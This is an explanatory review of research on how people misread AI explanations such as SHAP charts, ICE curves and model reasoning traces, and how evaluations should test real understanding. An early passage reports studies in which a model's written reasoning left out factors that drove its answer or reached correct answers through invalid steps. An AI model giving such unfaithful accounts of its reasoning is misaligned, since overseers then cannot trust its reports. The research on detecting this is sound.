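Participants chose correctly 29.0% of the time, when guessing would give 25%, and none reached 50%. A background in science or technology, familiarity with this kind of text and time spent on a question made no detectable difference. On 25 of the questions, at least half of the participants chose the same answer, but that answer was right for only 40% of those questions.

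One example shows why the task is so hard. The problem says that James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the later sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct answer is the earlier sentence "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," because without it the model starts to plan its calculation instead. A natural choice is the sentence that restates the problem, including the 60 metres, but deleting it changes little, presumably because the problem itself still contains the figure.

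The test therefore measures which sentences the model needs, and it can miss sentences it uses. If a fact appears twice, deleting either copy may have no effect, even though the model relies on having one of them. The census data caused a similar difficulty because it recorded education twice, and a model can use either copy. A reader who chose the restatement was wrong about what the model needed but may still have followed the argument well.

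The average also combines very different scores for the two models. Participants scored 37.8% on DeepSeek-R1's texts but 20.9% on Qwen3-32B's, which is worse than guessing, so their intuitions about Qwen's reasoning misled them. With only about 25 questions per model, however, a few unusual questions could account for much of the difference.

Even a perfect reader will fail if the logic of the text does not match the way the model produces it, so the poor results may not be the readers' fault. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) found such a mismatch in another model's answers to competition mathematics problems. It compared the logical links between steps with causal links, which it measured by blocking the model's attention to earlier steps. The causal links predicted the logical ones no better than a rule that linked each step to the nearest steps.

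Other research tests faithfulness without human readers. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) reviews studies in which a model's written reasoning omitted factors that had influenced its answer or reached a correct answer through invalid steps. Readers could catch an invalid step by checking it, but they could not detect an omitted factor just by checking the steps that were written down.

Even visible errors are easy to miss. Participants in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) found long reasoning texts repetitive and had trouble following them when the model corrected itself or changed direction. Some looked for errors in the initial plan, others in the key assumptions. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people who agreed with a model's answer were less likely to examine its reasoning and tended to trust it even when the reasoning was flawed.

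## What corrects a misreading?

In the best test so far, people recognised a chart's limits most often after using a chatbot that stated what the chart could not show and then provided a chart that could. The evidence for written summaries, training and explanation cards is much weaker, because researchers have mostly either asked people whether they felt they understood or not tested the remedy on anyone.

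### A chatbot that corrects the inference

In the nine interviews behind *Explanation Navigator*, an ordinary chatbot often failed to correct misreadings because it supplied the right chart without explaining why the first one was unsuitable. The researchers therefore built another chatbot.

Their new chatbot works in four steps:

1. It identifies what the user wants to know, for example which feature mattered most.
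2. It checks whether the chart on the screen can answer the question, using a written entry on that type of chart. The entry covers the chart's purpose, how the software makes it and what a reader cannot infer from it.
3. If the chart cannot answer the question, the chatbot explains why. An ICE curve, for instance, shows how the prediction would respond to other values of a feature, not how much the current value contributed.
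4. It then shows a chart that can answer the question and explains why this one is suitable. The original chart stays on the screen.

When the original chart is enough, the chatbot answers from it and skips the last two steps. A language model handles the conversation, but ordinary code calculates the charts.

The last two steps come from research on correcting misconceptions. Many people believe, for example, that summer is warm because the Earth is closer to the Sun. They may keep believing this after learning that the Earth's axis is tilted, because they have never had to compare the two ideas. A refutation text states the mistaken belief, explains why it is wrong (the Earth is farthest from the Sun during the northern summer) and gives the right explanation. According to the studies that Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi cite, refutation texts work better than correct information alone. A refutation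 also works better with a supporting explanation than without one.

### Did it improve understanding?

The online experiment had 316 participants, most with little knowledge of AI. Each saw either SHAP charts or ICE curves for credit applicants. One group received only the chart and a short note about what it showed, another used a version of the chatbot that stopped after explaining the chart's limits, and a third used the full version.

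Participants first studied two sample applicants, and those with a chatbot had to ask it at least five questions about each. All participants then answered ten questions about two new applicants, with no chatbot available. Four questions were within the chart's scope. The other six were outside it, so the correct answer to each was "cannot tell from this explanation".

| Correct answers | Chart and note | Chatbot that states limits | Chatbot that also supplies a suitable chart |
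|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, outside scope | 28.7% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| ICE, outside scope | 16.4% | 34.3% | 60.6% |
| SHAP, within scope | 67.6% | 79.2% | 80.4% |

Stating a chart's limits raised recognition of outside-scope questions by about 20 percentage points for both SHAP and ICE charts. Also supplying a suitable chart added 16 more points for SHAP and 26 for ICE. The full chatbot also raised accuracy on within-scope questions by 13.4 points for ICE, so participants had not just learned to answer "cannot tell" to every question.

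The paper reports overall accuracies for SHAP of 49.3% with the chart alone and 76.0% with the full chatbot. These do not match the figures for the two kinds of question, which average about 44% and 72% when weighted four to six. The improvement is about 27 points either way.

Seeing a second chart helped people recognise the limits of the first. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi suggest that the contrast between the two makes the scope of each clearer. People who learn only that a SHAP chart cannot show what to change still want to know, and may look for the answer in its bars anyway. Those who have seen an ICE curve show what to change know they can look there instead.

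### What the experiment leaves open

The two chatbot groups averaged 15.7 and 16.2 minutes for the whole study, compared with 10.1 for people who had only the chart. Extra time and attention could account for some of the chatbot groups' advantage, but not for why the full chatbot did better than the limited one, since those two groups took about equally long.

The researchers left out of the experiment a chatbot that supplied suitable charts without stating the limits, because that approach had failed in their interviews. The experiment therefore shows that a suitable chart helps once people know the limits, but not how much they would have learned from the chart alone.

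The test also closely resembled the lesson. The chatbot's written entries included misreadings from the interviews, and the test used much the same kinds of question as the interviews. Participants may have learned a few facts about one type of chart, such as that steepness is not importance, rather than a general habit of asking what a chart can show. They took the test immediately, so nobody knows whether they would have remembered these facts a week later. Practitioners might learn faster because they know how models work, or more slowly because they have been misreading the same charts for years.

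Getting people to ask questions is probably the biggest practical difficulty. The chatbot can correct a misreading only if a question reveals it, and someone who has already read an answer off the curve has no reason to ask. Participants had to ask at least ten questions in all, and averaged 11.4 with the limited chatbot and 12.1 with the full one. Probably few would have asked that many by choice.

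### Written text beside the chart

Participants' ratings did not reflect most of the improvement, so a designer who relied on them might have abandoned a remedy that worked. The three groups did not differ significantly in how easy they found their chart to understand. People who had learned the limits of the SHAP chart even gave it lower ratings for having enough detail than people who had seen only the chart and note, presumably because they knew what was missing.

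Studies of written explanations have relied on readers' ratings of their own understanding. *ContextualSHAP* (Dwiyanti, Wibisono and Nambo, 2025) describes a software package that sends a language model SHAP values and charts, along with descriptions of the features and the purpose of the model being explained. The language model then writes an explanation for either a general reader or an expert. Five lay participants and two doctors rated how well they understood explanations of a model that predicts liver disease, on a scale from 1 to 5.

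| Average rating | SHAP chart only | With text from a simple prompt | With text written for the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lay participants | 1.55 | 2.64 | 3.28 |
| Doctors | 3.25 | 3.9 | 4.2 |

Lay participants' confidence that they had understood the model's reasoning rose from 1.6 to 3.8, but nobody tested whether they had understood it. In the study by Chromik and colleagues, most people lowered similar ratings after a test.

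The published example of the text gives reason for doubt. In it, the language model writes that one patient's high level of a liver enzyme pushed the prediction towards disease, and adds that the level may indicate bile duct problems, "possibly due to alcohol use". The first part comes from the SHAP chart, but the rest is an outside-scope inference based on general medical knowledge. A lay reader cannot tell the two apart, and may conclude that the prediction model has detected signs of drinking.

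The language model also misread some charts. During development, Dwiyanti and colleagues found that it sometimes confused the average prediction with the prediction for the individual patient. They added definitions of both to its instructions, but do not report how often the error occurred before or after.

The other study had more participants but the same weakness. In *CHiRPE*, Fong, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a system that estimates a young person's risk of psychosis from the transcript of a clinical interview. They asked 28 clinical experts to rate seven ways of explaining its predictions, again from 1 to 5. A standard SHAP chart of single words averaged 2.18, while a chart of symptoms with a written summary averaged 4.32. Text-only formats were rated about as highly, with averages between 4.08 and 4.25.

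The standard chart deserved its low rating, since a word such as "feel" means little to a clinician without the sentence it came from. But the written summaries mainly describe the patient. The software finds the passage that contributed most to the prediction, and a language model rewrites it as a clinical note with a quotation. The published example describes a person's recurrent guilt and never mentions the prediction. Clinicians may have rated the summaries highly because they are good case notes, regardless of how much they reveal about the system.

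An automated check found that 6.76% of statements in the summaries contradicted their source. Fong and colleagues did not test comprehension, so it is unknown whether clinicians would notice such errors. The ratings are still useful for choosing a format that clinicians are willing to read.

### Training and entry checks

A tool's provider could instead train people before they see any charts, and have them answer some questions before they start. In *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025) did this with six clinicians who treat prostate cancer. The clinicians watched a ten-minute video about the task and the SHAP charts, then answered ten questions. Anyone who got a question wrong had to review a detailed explanation before continuing.

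Each clinician then compared two models' SHAP charts for 36 patients and chose the prediction they thought was better. Both models estimated the chance of surviving ten years after treatment and were about equally accurate. One could learn any pattern, including that survival sometimes improves as the cancer becomes more advanced. The other was constrained so that a higher value for any of nine features, such as age and cancer stage, could never raise its estimate if everything else stayed the same. The constraints came from a survey of clinicians, so one would expect trained clinicians to prefer the constrained model.

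Clinicians chose the constrained model 47.7% of the time, no better than chance. They did somewhat better when the two charts differed more. Each additional unit of difference, measured by adding up the gaps between the models' SHAP values, raised the odds of choosing the constrained model by about a third. Vallon and colleagues treat this as early evidence that clinicians can tell such models apart. But the clinicians were equally confident whichever model they chose, at about 2.6 out of 5.

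The result does not show that training is useless, because no untrained clinicians did the task for comparison. The charts may also have been unsuitable for the task. The two models differ in how their predictions change with a feature, which a SHAP chart for a single patient does not show. A clinician might notice if an advanced stage seemed to improve a patient's chances, but many violations would not be visible in the chart, so training could not help clinicians find them there.

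The entry check tested only the easiest kind of understanding. Its published questions about the charts asked for the patient's age and treatment, the most important feature, and the features that raised the predicted chance of survival. A clinician could answer all of these and still read a negative score as advice. The check would be more useful if it included some questions that clinicians cannot answer from the chart, followed by corrections that explain why they can't.

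Teaching people without correcting their misreadings seems to help little, judging by how they did after the tutorial in the 2020 survey and after the short note in the 2026 experiment.

### Explanation cards

Günther and colleagues want providers to state in advance what a reader can infer from each explanation. Their explanation cards combine an ordinary explanation with the results of extra calculations about the model, written up in plain language. The provider can do this much better than the reader because it can run the model on as many cases as necessary.

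A 32-year-old who earns 50,000 dollars a year and has 4,000 dollars in an account learns from a counterfactual explanation that a balance of 14,000 would have secured a loan. The applicant could save 5,000 dollars a year and reapply at 34 with that balance. This plan makes two assumptions that the counterfactual doesn't guarantee: that the bank's model will treat a 34-year-old the same way, and that a balance above 14,000 is no worse than exactly 14,000.

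To check, the provider looks for limits around the counterfactual within which the answer stays the same. If $f(x)$ is the model's score for an applicant $x$ and $t$ is the score needed for approval, the counterfactual is stable when there are lower limits $l$ and upper limits $u$ such that

$$f(x) \geq t \quad \text{whenever } l < x < u$$

Each feature has its own limits, which can be infinite, and the counterfactual itself has to lie between them. If the upper limit for age were 33, the applicant's plan could fail.

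In an example using German credit data, the card's advice to an applicant is to open a savings account and build up 100 Deutschmarks. According to the card, any larger amount will also do, housing and other loans make no difference, and the advice no longer holds if the applicant opens a checking account. The card also includes a warning that a change of job or in the number of dependants could alter the decision. The example uses a decision tree, which makes the limits of the advice easy to find. For a more complex model, the limits might be so narrow that the advice is useless in practice, but the card would at least show this.

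The card for SHAP adds dotted lines to the dependence plot. The software takes similar patients, changes each one's age while keeping everything else fixed, and draws the largest and smallest changes in the prediction. In the made-up angina model from earlier, being older raises the output by 7 for patients without angina and lowers it by 1 for patients with angina. The dotted lines would therefore mark changes of −1 and +7, showing the doctor that the plot's upward slope may not be the effect of age on a particular patient. In an additive model, the two lines would coincide.

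The cards are still a proposal, and Günther and colleagues leave user studies to future work. The loan card is probably easy to follow, but the SHAP card adds two lines and a fitted curve for readers to interpret on a chart that is already hard to read. The researchers hope others will develop simpler versions.

The chatbot's designers disagree with part of this approach. They argue that a tool should state a limit only when a question makes it relevant, because a full list leaves readers to work out which limits matter. But a card also reaches people who never think to ask. A short card on the few most common misreadings, with a chatbot for everything else, might combine these advantages, though nobody has tested it.

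Regulation may give providers a reason to try cards. From December 2027, the EU's AI Act will require many high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations that use them to interpret their output properly. Günther and colleagues argue that cards could help providers meet this requirement, although a card could satisfy a regulator and still be confusing to doctors.

### Designs that demand effort

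Cards and written summaries are meant to make explanations easier to use. In *Sensible AI*, Kaur, Adar and colleagues (2022) argue that tools should sometimes make people work harder. They draw on the organisational theorist Karl Weick, who studied how people make sense of surprising events. In Weick's account, people notice a few cues, fit them into a story that suits their identity and their audience, and stop looking once the story is plausible, because they care less about whether it is accurate.

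One of their examples is a radiologist who uses a model to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. A saliency map highlights parts of the lungs, but also a marker at the edge of the image that happens to correlate with the diagnosis in the training data. A radiologist who sees the map straight away might assume the marker is highlighted because the patient coughed and moved during the scan. If the software first asked the radiologist which parts of the image ought to matter, the highlighted marker would be harder to explain away.

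Kaur and colleagues suggest several other ways to make people stop and think:

- Show a doctor patients with similar symptoms but different diagnoses.
- Flag predictions that the model is unsure about.
- Display the least important features instead of the most important ones.
- Occasionally ask whether an importance score makes sense.
- Have several colleagues review a case separately before they discuss it.

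The ideas come partly from organisations such as air traffic control centres and nuclear power plants, which avoid disasters by treating small anomalies as warnings. The paper does not test these ideas on users. The 2024 experiment by some of the same researchers gives them mixed support. Practitioners who had to find or build their own explanations did best, but those who struggled with interactive dashboards gained nothing from the effort. Effort seems to help when it goes into thinking about the model rather than working out the software.

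Flagging uncertain predictions can also miss cases where the model relies on the wrong feature. A model that relies on a marker at the edge of an X-ray may still give its answer with high confidence, so the case would not be flagged. Doctors who get used to the flags might check unflagged cases less carefully than before.

The obvious objection is that busy people will avoid a tool that slows them down. The clinicians in the studies of written text wanted less to read. The two doctors who tried ContextualSHAP preferred short, focused explanations, and several of the experts who commented on CHiRPE asked for bullet points or sentence fragments. A radiologist with dozens of scans to read is unlikely to write down a prediction before each one.

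Designs that take more effort to use are easier to justify when a team is deciding whether to deploy a model, because the team makes that decision once and an error can affect every later case. An hour is little time to spend at that stage on writing down what the model ought to rely on and comparing this with the charts. Practitioners also do most of their chart reading during development, so a tool could require more effort from them then than from a doctor on a ward.

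## How should a tool's evaluation test understanding?

An evaluation should ask people both what an explanation shows and what it leaves open, and score the two kinds of question separately. Few evaluations of interpretability tools do this. Most papers in the field do not test people, and many of the rest measure only whether people feel they understand.

### How often do papers test people?

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched Scopus, a database of research literature, and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 had a phrase such as "user evaluation" or "human experiment" in the title or abstract. Three people scored each of these. They found a test with people in 128 papers and none in 109, and judged 16 to be off topic. The title's figure comes from the 128 papers, which are 0.7% of the 18,254.

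The true share is almost certainly higher. The search looked for "human" or "user" shortly before a word such as "test", "feedback" or "interview", but "study" was not on the list, so it would miss an abstract that mentions "a user study" or "an online study with 316 participants". *Explanation Navigator*, *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* and the 2020 and 2024 studies by Kaur and colleagues all tested people, but none of their abstracts contains a matching phrase. Suh and colleagues did not score the other 18,001 papers, so the number of missed tests is unknown. They point out that even a tenfold error would raise the share only to 7%.

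An earlier review that they cite covered 300 papers from leading AI conferences and found that about one in five included tests with users. Its figure is probably the better guide for such conferences, since a review of 300 papers does not have to rely on phrases in abstracts. By either figure, most papers offer no evidence that anyone understood the explanations.

Existing tests are often weak. Of the 128 papers, 13 did not report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. Many asked only whether people found the method explainable, or compared it with an obviously worse explanation, such as one with grammatical errors. *Who Benefits from AI Explanations?* (Peixoto, Pandey and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 79 user evaluations and found that many measured understanding by asking people to rate their own.

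### What each measure detects and misses

| Measure | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Reading off a value | Whether people can find information in a chart | Whether they know what the value means |
| Describing an axis in one's own words | Wrong beliefs about the unit, the baseline or the quantity itself | Knowledge that people don't bother to write down |
| Questions whose right answer is "cannot tell" | Conclusions that go beyond the explanation | Misreadings that nobody thought to ask about |
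| Predicting the model's output | Whether people have a working picture of the model | Their reasons, and whether the picture came from the explanation |
| Finding a planted fault | Whether people can use the explanation to check a model | Whether those who fail misread the chart or lacked knowledge of the subject |
| Reacting to a deliberately wrong explanation | Whether people respond to an explanation's content or just to its presence | Doubts they keep to themselves, and whether they blame the model or the tool |
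| Rating one's own understanding | Whether people feel they understand | Whether they do |

Many evaluations ask people to predict a model's output because predictions are easy to score. But someone who knows that most similar applicants are refused may correctly predict that a model will refuse a loan without understanding the model. *Micro-entries* (Block and Ragan, 2020) recommends asking people how confident they are in each prediction and why they made it.

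Block and Ragan also criticise studies that measure understanding only once, at the end. They propose asking users to write down repeatedly, as they work, what patterns they have noticed and how they explain them. These notes could show which chart led to a mistaken belief. But writing notes makes people reflect, which ordinary users may not do, so the method is better for finding misreadings than for estimating how common they are.

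An evaluation is most informative when it uses both planted faults and deliberately wrong explanations. A good reader should doubt the data when they contain an error and the chart when researchers have scrambled it. The 2020 survey by Kaur and colleagues gave people no way to tell these situations apart. A fairer test would let them change an input and see whether the model responds as the chart suggests.

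### Scoring "cannot tell" answers

Questions with the answer "cannot tell" are the most direct test of whether people know an explanation's limits, but a single overall score makes them misleading. *Explanation Navigator* used ten questions, four within the chart's scope and six outside it. Three imaginary participants show the problem:

| Participant | Within scope | Outside scope | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
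| Answers "cannot tell" every time | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| Reads the chart perfectly but never answers "cannot tell" | 100% | 0% | 40% |
| Reads the chart perfectly and knows its limits | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The person who ignores the chart scores higher than the one who reads it perfectly. They would also have outscored the real participants who had only a chart and a short note, whose overall accuracy was 49.3% for SHAP and 40.1% for ICE curves. With equal numbers of both kinds of question, the first two participants would each score 50%, but the overall score would still not show that they make opposite mistakes.

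Separate scores also show whether a remedy has taught people a chart's limits or just made them cautious. Suppose it only makes people switch to "cannot tell" on a random fraction $c$ of all questions. If $A_{\text{in}}$ and $A_{\text{out}}$ are their original accuracies within and outside scope, the new ones will be

$$A'_{\text{in}} = A_{\text{in}}(1-c), \qquad A'_{\text{out}} = A_{\text{out}} + c\,(1-A_{\text{out}})$$

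With SHAP charts, the full chatbot raised outside-scope accuracy from 28.7% to 65.7% and within-scope accuracy from 67.6% to 80.4%. Caution alone would produce the outside-scope rise if $c$ were about 0.52, but within-scope accuracy would then have fallen to about 33%. Even unchanged within-scope accuracy would have ruled out caution as the only explanation.

It would not rule out a narrower habit. Each participant saw only one type of chart, and those with SHAP charts could have learned to answer "cannot tell" whenever a question mentioned changing a feature, because their charts could answer none of those questions. Showing everyone both types would prevent this, because an ICE curve does answer them.

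### What confidence ratings are worth

People's confidence is a poor substitute for testing their understanding. In the 2020 survey, practitioners who read the charts more accurately tended to be more confident (a correlation of 0.49), but in the 2024 experiment by Kaur and colleagues, those with more correct answers tended to be less confident (−0.25). Confidence accounted for about 24% of the variation in accuracy in the first study and 6% in the second.

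The likely reason is that people could read the answers off a chart in 2020 but had to reason about the model in 2024. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, confidence likewise changed direction depending on whether an explanation stated something or left it open. High confidence is therefore a moderately good sign when the answer is on the chart, but may be a bad one otherwise.

Tool makers cannot rely on their own confidence that they understand their tools. Suh and colleagues cite earlier work in which experts were vastly overconfident about their understanding of methods they had helped create.

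Confidence ratings are still worth collecting for each answer because they can reveal overconfidence. If people say they are 80% sure of their answers to outside-scope questions but get 40% right, they are overconfident by 40 percentage points. A tool that widens this gap does harm even if accuracy stays the same, since people rarely check an answer they feel sure of.

### What does guessing the object measure?

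A carefully run test with people can still fail to measure understanding. *MorphoSHAP* (Prabhakaran, Rocchi and Franchi, 2026) introduces a way to explain image classifiers that divides a picture into shapes and gives each one a SHAP value. A chart might show that a large elongated shape contributed +0.41 to the prediction.

In the test, 43 people each saw 20 pictures with everything hidden except the part an explanation method had scored as most important. A heat map appeared beside each picture. Participants chose what the object was from four options or answered "Not sure". The visible area was the same size for all four methods.

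| Method | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, an older heat-map method | 91.7% |
| MorphoSHAP | 89.7% |
| ShapBPT | 85.6% |
| PartitionSHAP | 81.6% |

Prabhakaran and colleagues showed participants part of a photograph and asked them to name the object in it, whatever the model had predicted. They call this task forward simulation, but that term usually means predicting a model's output. Their task measures whether people can recognise the object from the visible part of the photograph.

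Asking people to guess a model's answer from an explanation can reward a bad explanation. Suppose a model identifies ships by the water around them. A faithful explanation would reveal water, and people might fail to guess "ship". An unfaithful one that revealed the hull would score very well while hiding the model's reliance on water. The paper's automated tests included a set of bird photographs in which the background is a misleading clue. Asking people whether a model trained on those photographs relied on the bird or the background would have tested understanding.

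Participants also chose the heat map they found clearest and most accurate for each picture, and picked MorphoSHAP's 60.1% of the time. They could see the original photograph and its correct label, so they could have picked the map that best outlined the object. The test also left out the shape names and signed scores that distinguish MorphoSHAP from other methods, so nobody had to explain what a score such as "+0.41" meant.

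Prabhakaran and colleagues conclude that MorphoSHAP imposed the lowest mental load because its median decision time was the shortest, at 6.78 seconds. But they found no significant difference in decision time between the methods.

### Can automated scores replace people?

Many papers rely mainly on scores that require no human participants. Insertion, for example, adds features back in order of importance and measures how quickly the model's confidence rises. Sparsity measures how far an explanation concentrates on a few features, on the theory that shorter explanations are easier to follow.

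Oliveira e Silva and colleagues checked whether such scores predict how people respond to eight versions of SHAP. After each case, participants rated the explanation as clear or confusing.

| Version of SHAP | Insertion score | Odds of a "clear" rating, relative to average |
|---|---|---|
| Compares the case only with others whose model output is in a chosen range | 0.95 (highest) | 0.68 |
| Fills in each missing feature independently | 0.75 (joint lowest) | 1.52 |

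The version with the highest insertion score was also the sparsest, but people found it confusing. In an analysis of individual cases, no automated score was associated with higher clarity or confidence, and sparser explanations were associated with lower confidence. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues conclude that such scores are useful for debugging an explanation method but cannot replace tests with people.

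Their study has a similar gap, because a rating of "clear" does not show that someone has understood. The version people found clearest did not significantly raise their confidence, and the three that raised confidence most were not rated significantly clearer. No version improved decisions. Because the study did not ask what the bars meant, we cannot tell whether people misread the charts or read them correctly and found nothing useful.

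### A minimal protocol

A tool's developers could run an adequate test with about 135 people, in three groups of 45. One group uses the new tool, another uses a standard chart such as a SHAP bar chart, and a third gets the model and data without explanations. Everyone has the same model, time and pay. The third group is necessary because a new tool can work better than a standard chart but worse than no explanation. At the 25 dollars per person that Kaur and colleagues paid in 2024, the participants would cost about 3,400 dollars.

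Participants should be people who would use the tool and who had no part in making it. A short practical task is a better way to screen them than a self-rating. Practitioners deserve particular attention because reviews can overlook them. Peixoto and colleagues reviewed 79 evaluations, of which 29 tested experts in fields such as medicine, 33 tested lay participants and 17 tested a mixture, but they excluded any study that tested only developers. Only one of the 79 included people who reported a visual impairment, though most explanations are pictures.

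Before writing the questions, the authors should interview a few users to find out what they wrongly infer from the tool. The questions can then cover the same information for two types of chart, so that the wording doesn't give away the answer:

| Question about a loan applicant | SHAP chart | ICE curves |
|---|---|---|
| Which feature moved the score furthest from the average? | Answerable | Cannot tell |
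| Did the current payment record raise or lower the score? | Answerable | Cannot tell |
| Would a better payment record raise the score? | Cannot tell | Answerable |
| Which single change would bring the score to 50? | Cannot tell | Answerable |

Asking these about two applicants gives 16 questions, half of them out of scope. The groups with charts should also describe one axis in their own words, and someone who doesn't know which group each participant was in should mark the answers. For a page describing an internal feature of a language model, an answerable question might be which passage activated the feature most. An out-of-scope question might be whether switching the feature off would change the model's answer, since the page alone cannot show this.

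All three groups then judge two models, one with a planted fault and one without, so that evaluators don't mistake general distrust for good judgement. People who reject the faulty model should say what is wrong with it.

The authors should write down in advance what would count as success. A reasonable minimum has three parts:

- Outside-scope accuracy is higher with the new tool than with the standard chart.
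- The results rule out a fall of 15 points or more in within-scope accuracy.
- More people tell the faulty model from the sound one than in the group without explanations.

The 15-point limit is tight enough to detect mere caution. By the earlier formula, caution that raised outside-scope accuracy from 30% to 50% would lower within-scope accuracy from 70% to 50%, a drop of 20 points.

With 45 people per group, the test has about an 80% chance of detecting a 20-point difference in outside-scope accuracy, if individual scores have a standard deviation of about 33 points. It is less sensitive to differences in how well people judge the models. It would probably detect an increase from 50% to 78% in the share of people who judge both models correctly, but it could easily miss a smaller one. Failing the third part would therefore not prove the tool useless, but its developers could not claim that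 it helps people find faults.

### Is task performance all that matters?

Some would say most of this protocol is unnecessary. People use interpretability tools to make better decisions, so an evaluation should measure those decisions. If fraud analysts catch more fraud with a chart, it hardly matters whether they can define a SHAP value. Understanding also doesn't guarantee good decisions, since accurate beliefs about a tool helped practitioners only slightly in the 2024 experiment.

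This is a good argument for including a decision task, and a tool that improves nobody's decisions is of little use, however well people understand it. But a decision task covers only the cases that the researchers chose. Someone who reads negative SHAP values as advice to increase a feature might still get 19 of 20 test cases right. That person scores 95% but may fail on an unusual model, which is when a practitioner most needs the chart. Questions about scope can expose the misreading before it causes such a failure.

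It is also hard to tell from decision tasks why a tool failed. If people misread the chart, better labels or training might help, but if they read it correctly and still make no better decisions, the tool needs to provide different information. *Explanation Navigator* recommends using questions about scope alongside decision tasks to check whether good performance comes from a valid reading.

Many decisions practitioners make have no known right answer at the time. A team deciding whether to deploy a model may not learn for months whether it chose correctly, but it can find out the same day whether its members have misread the charts.
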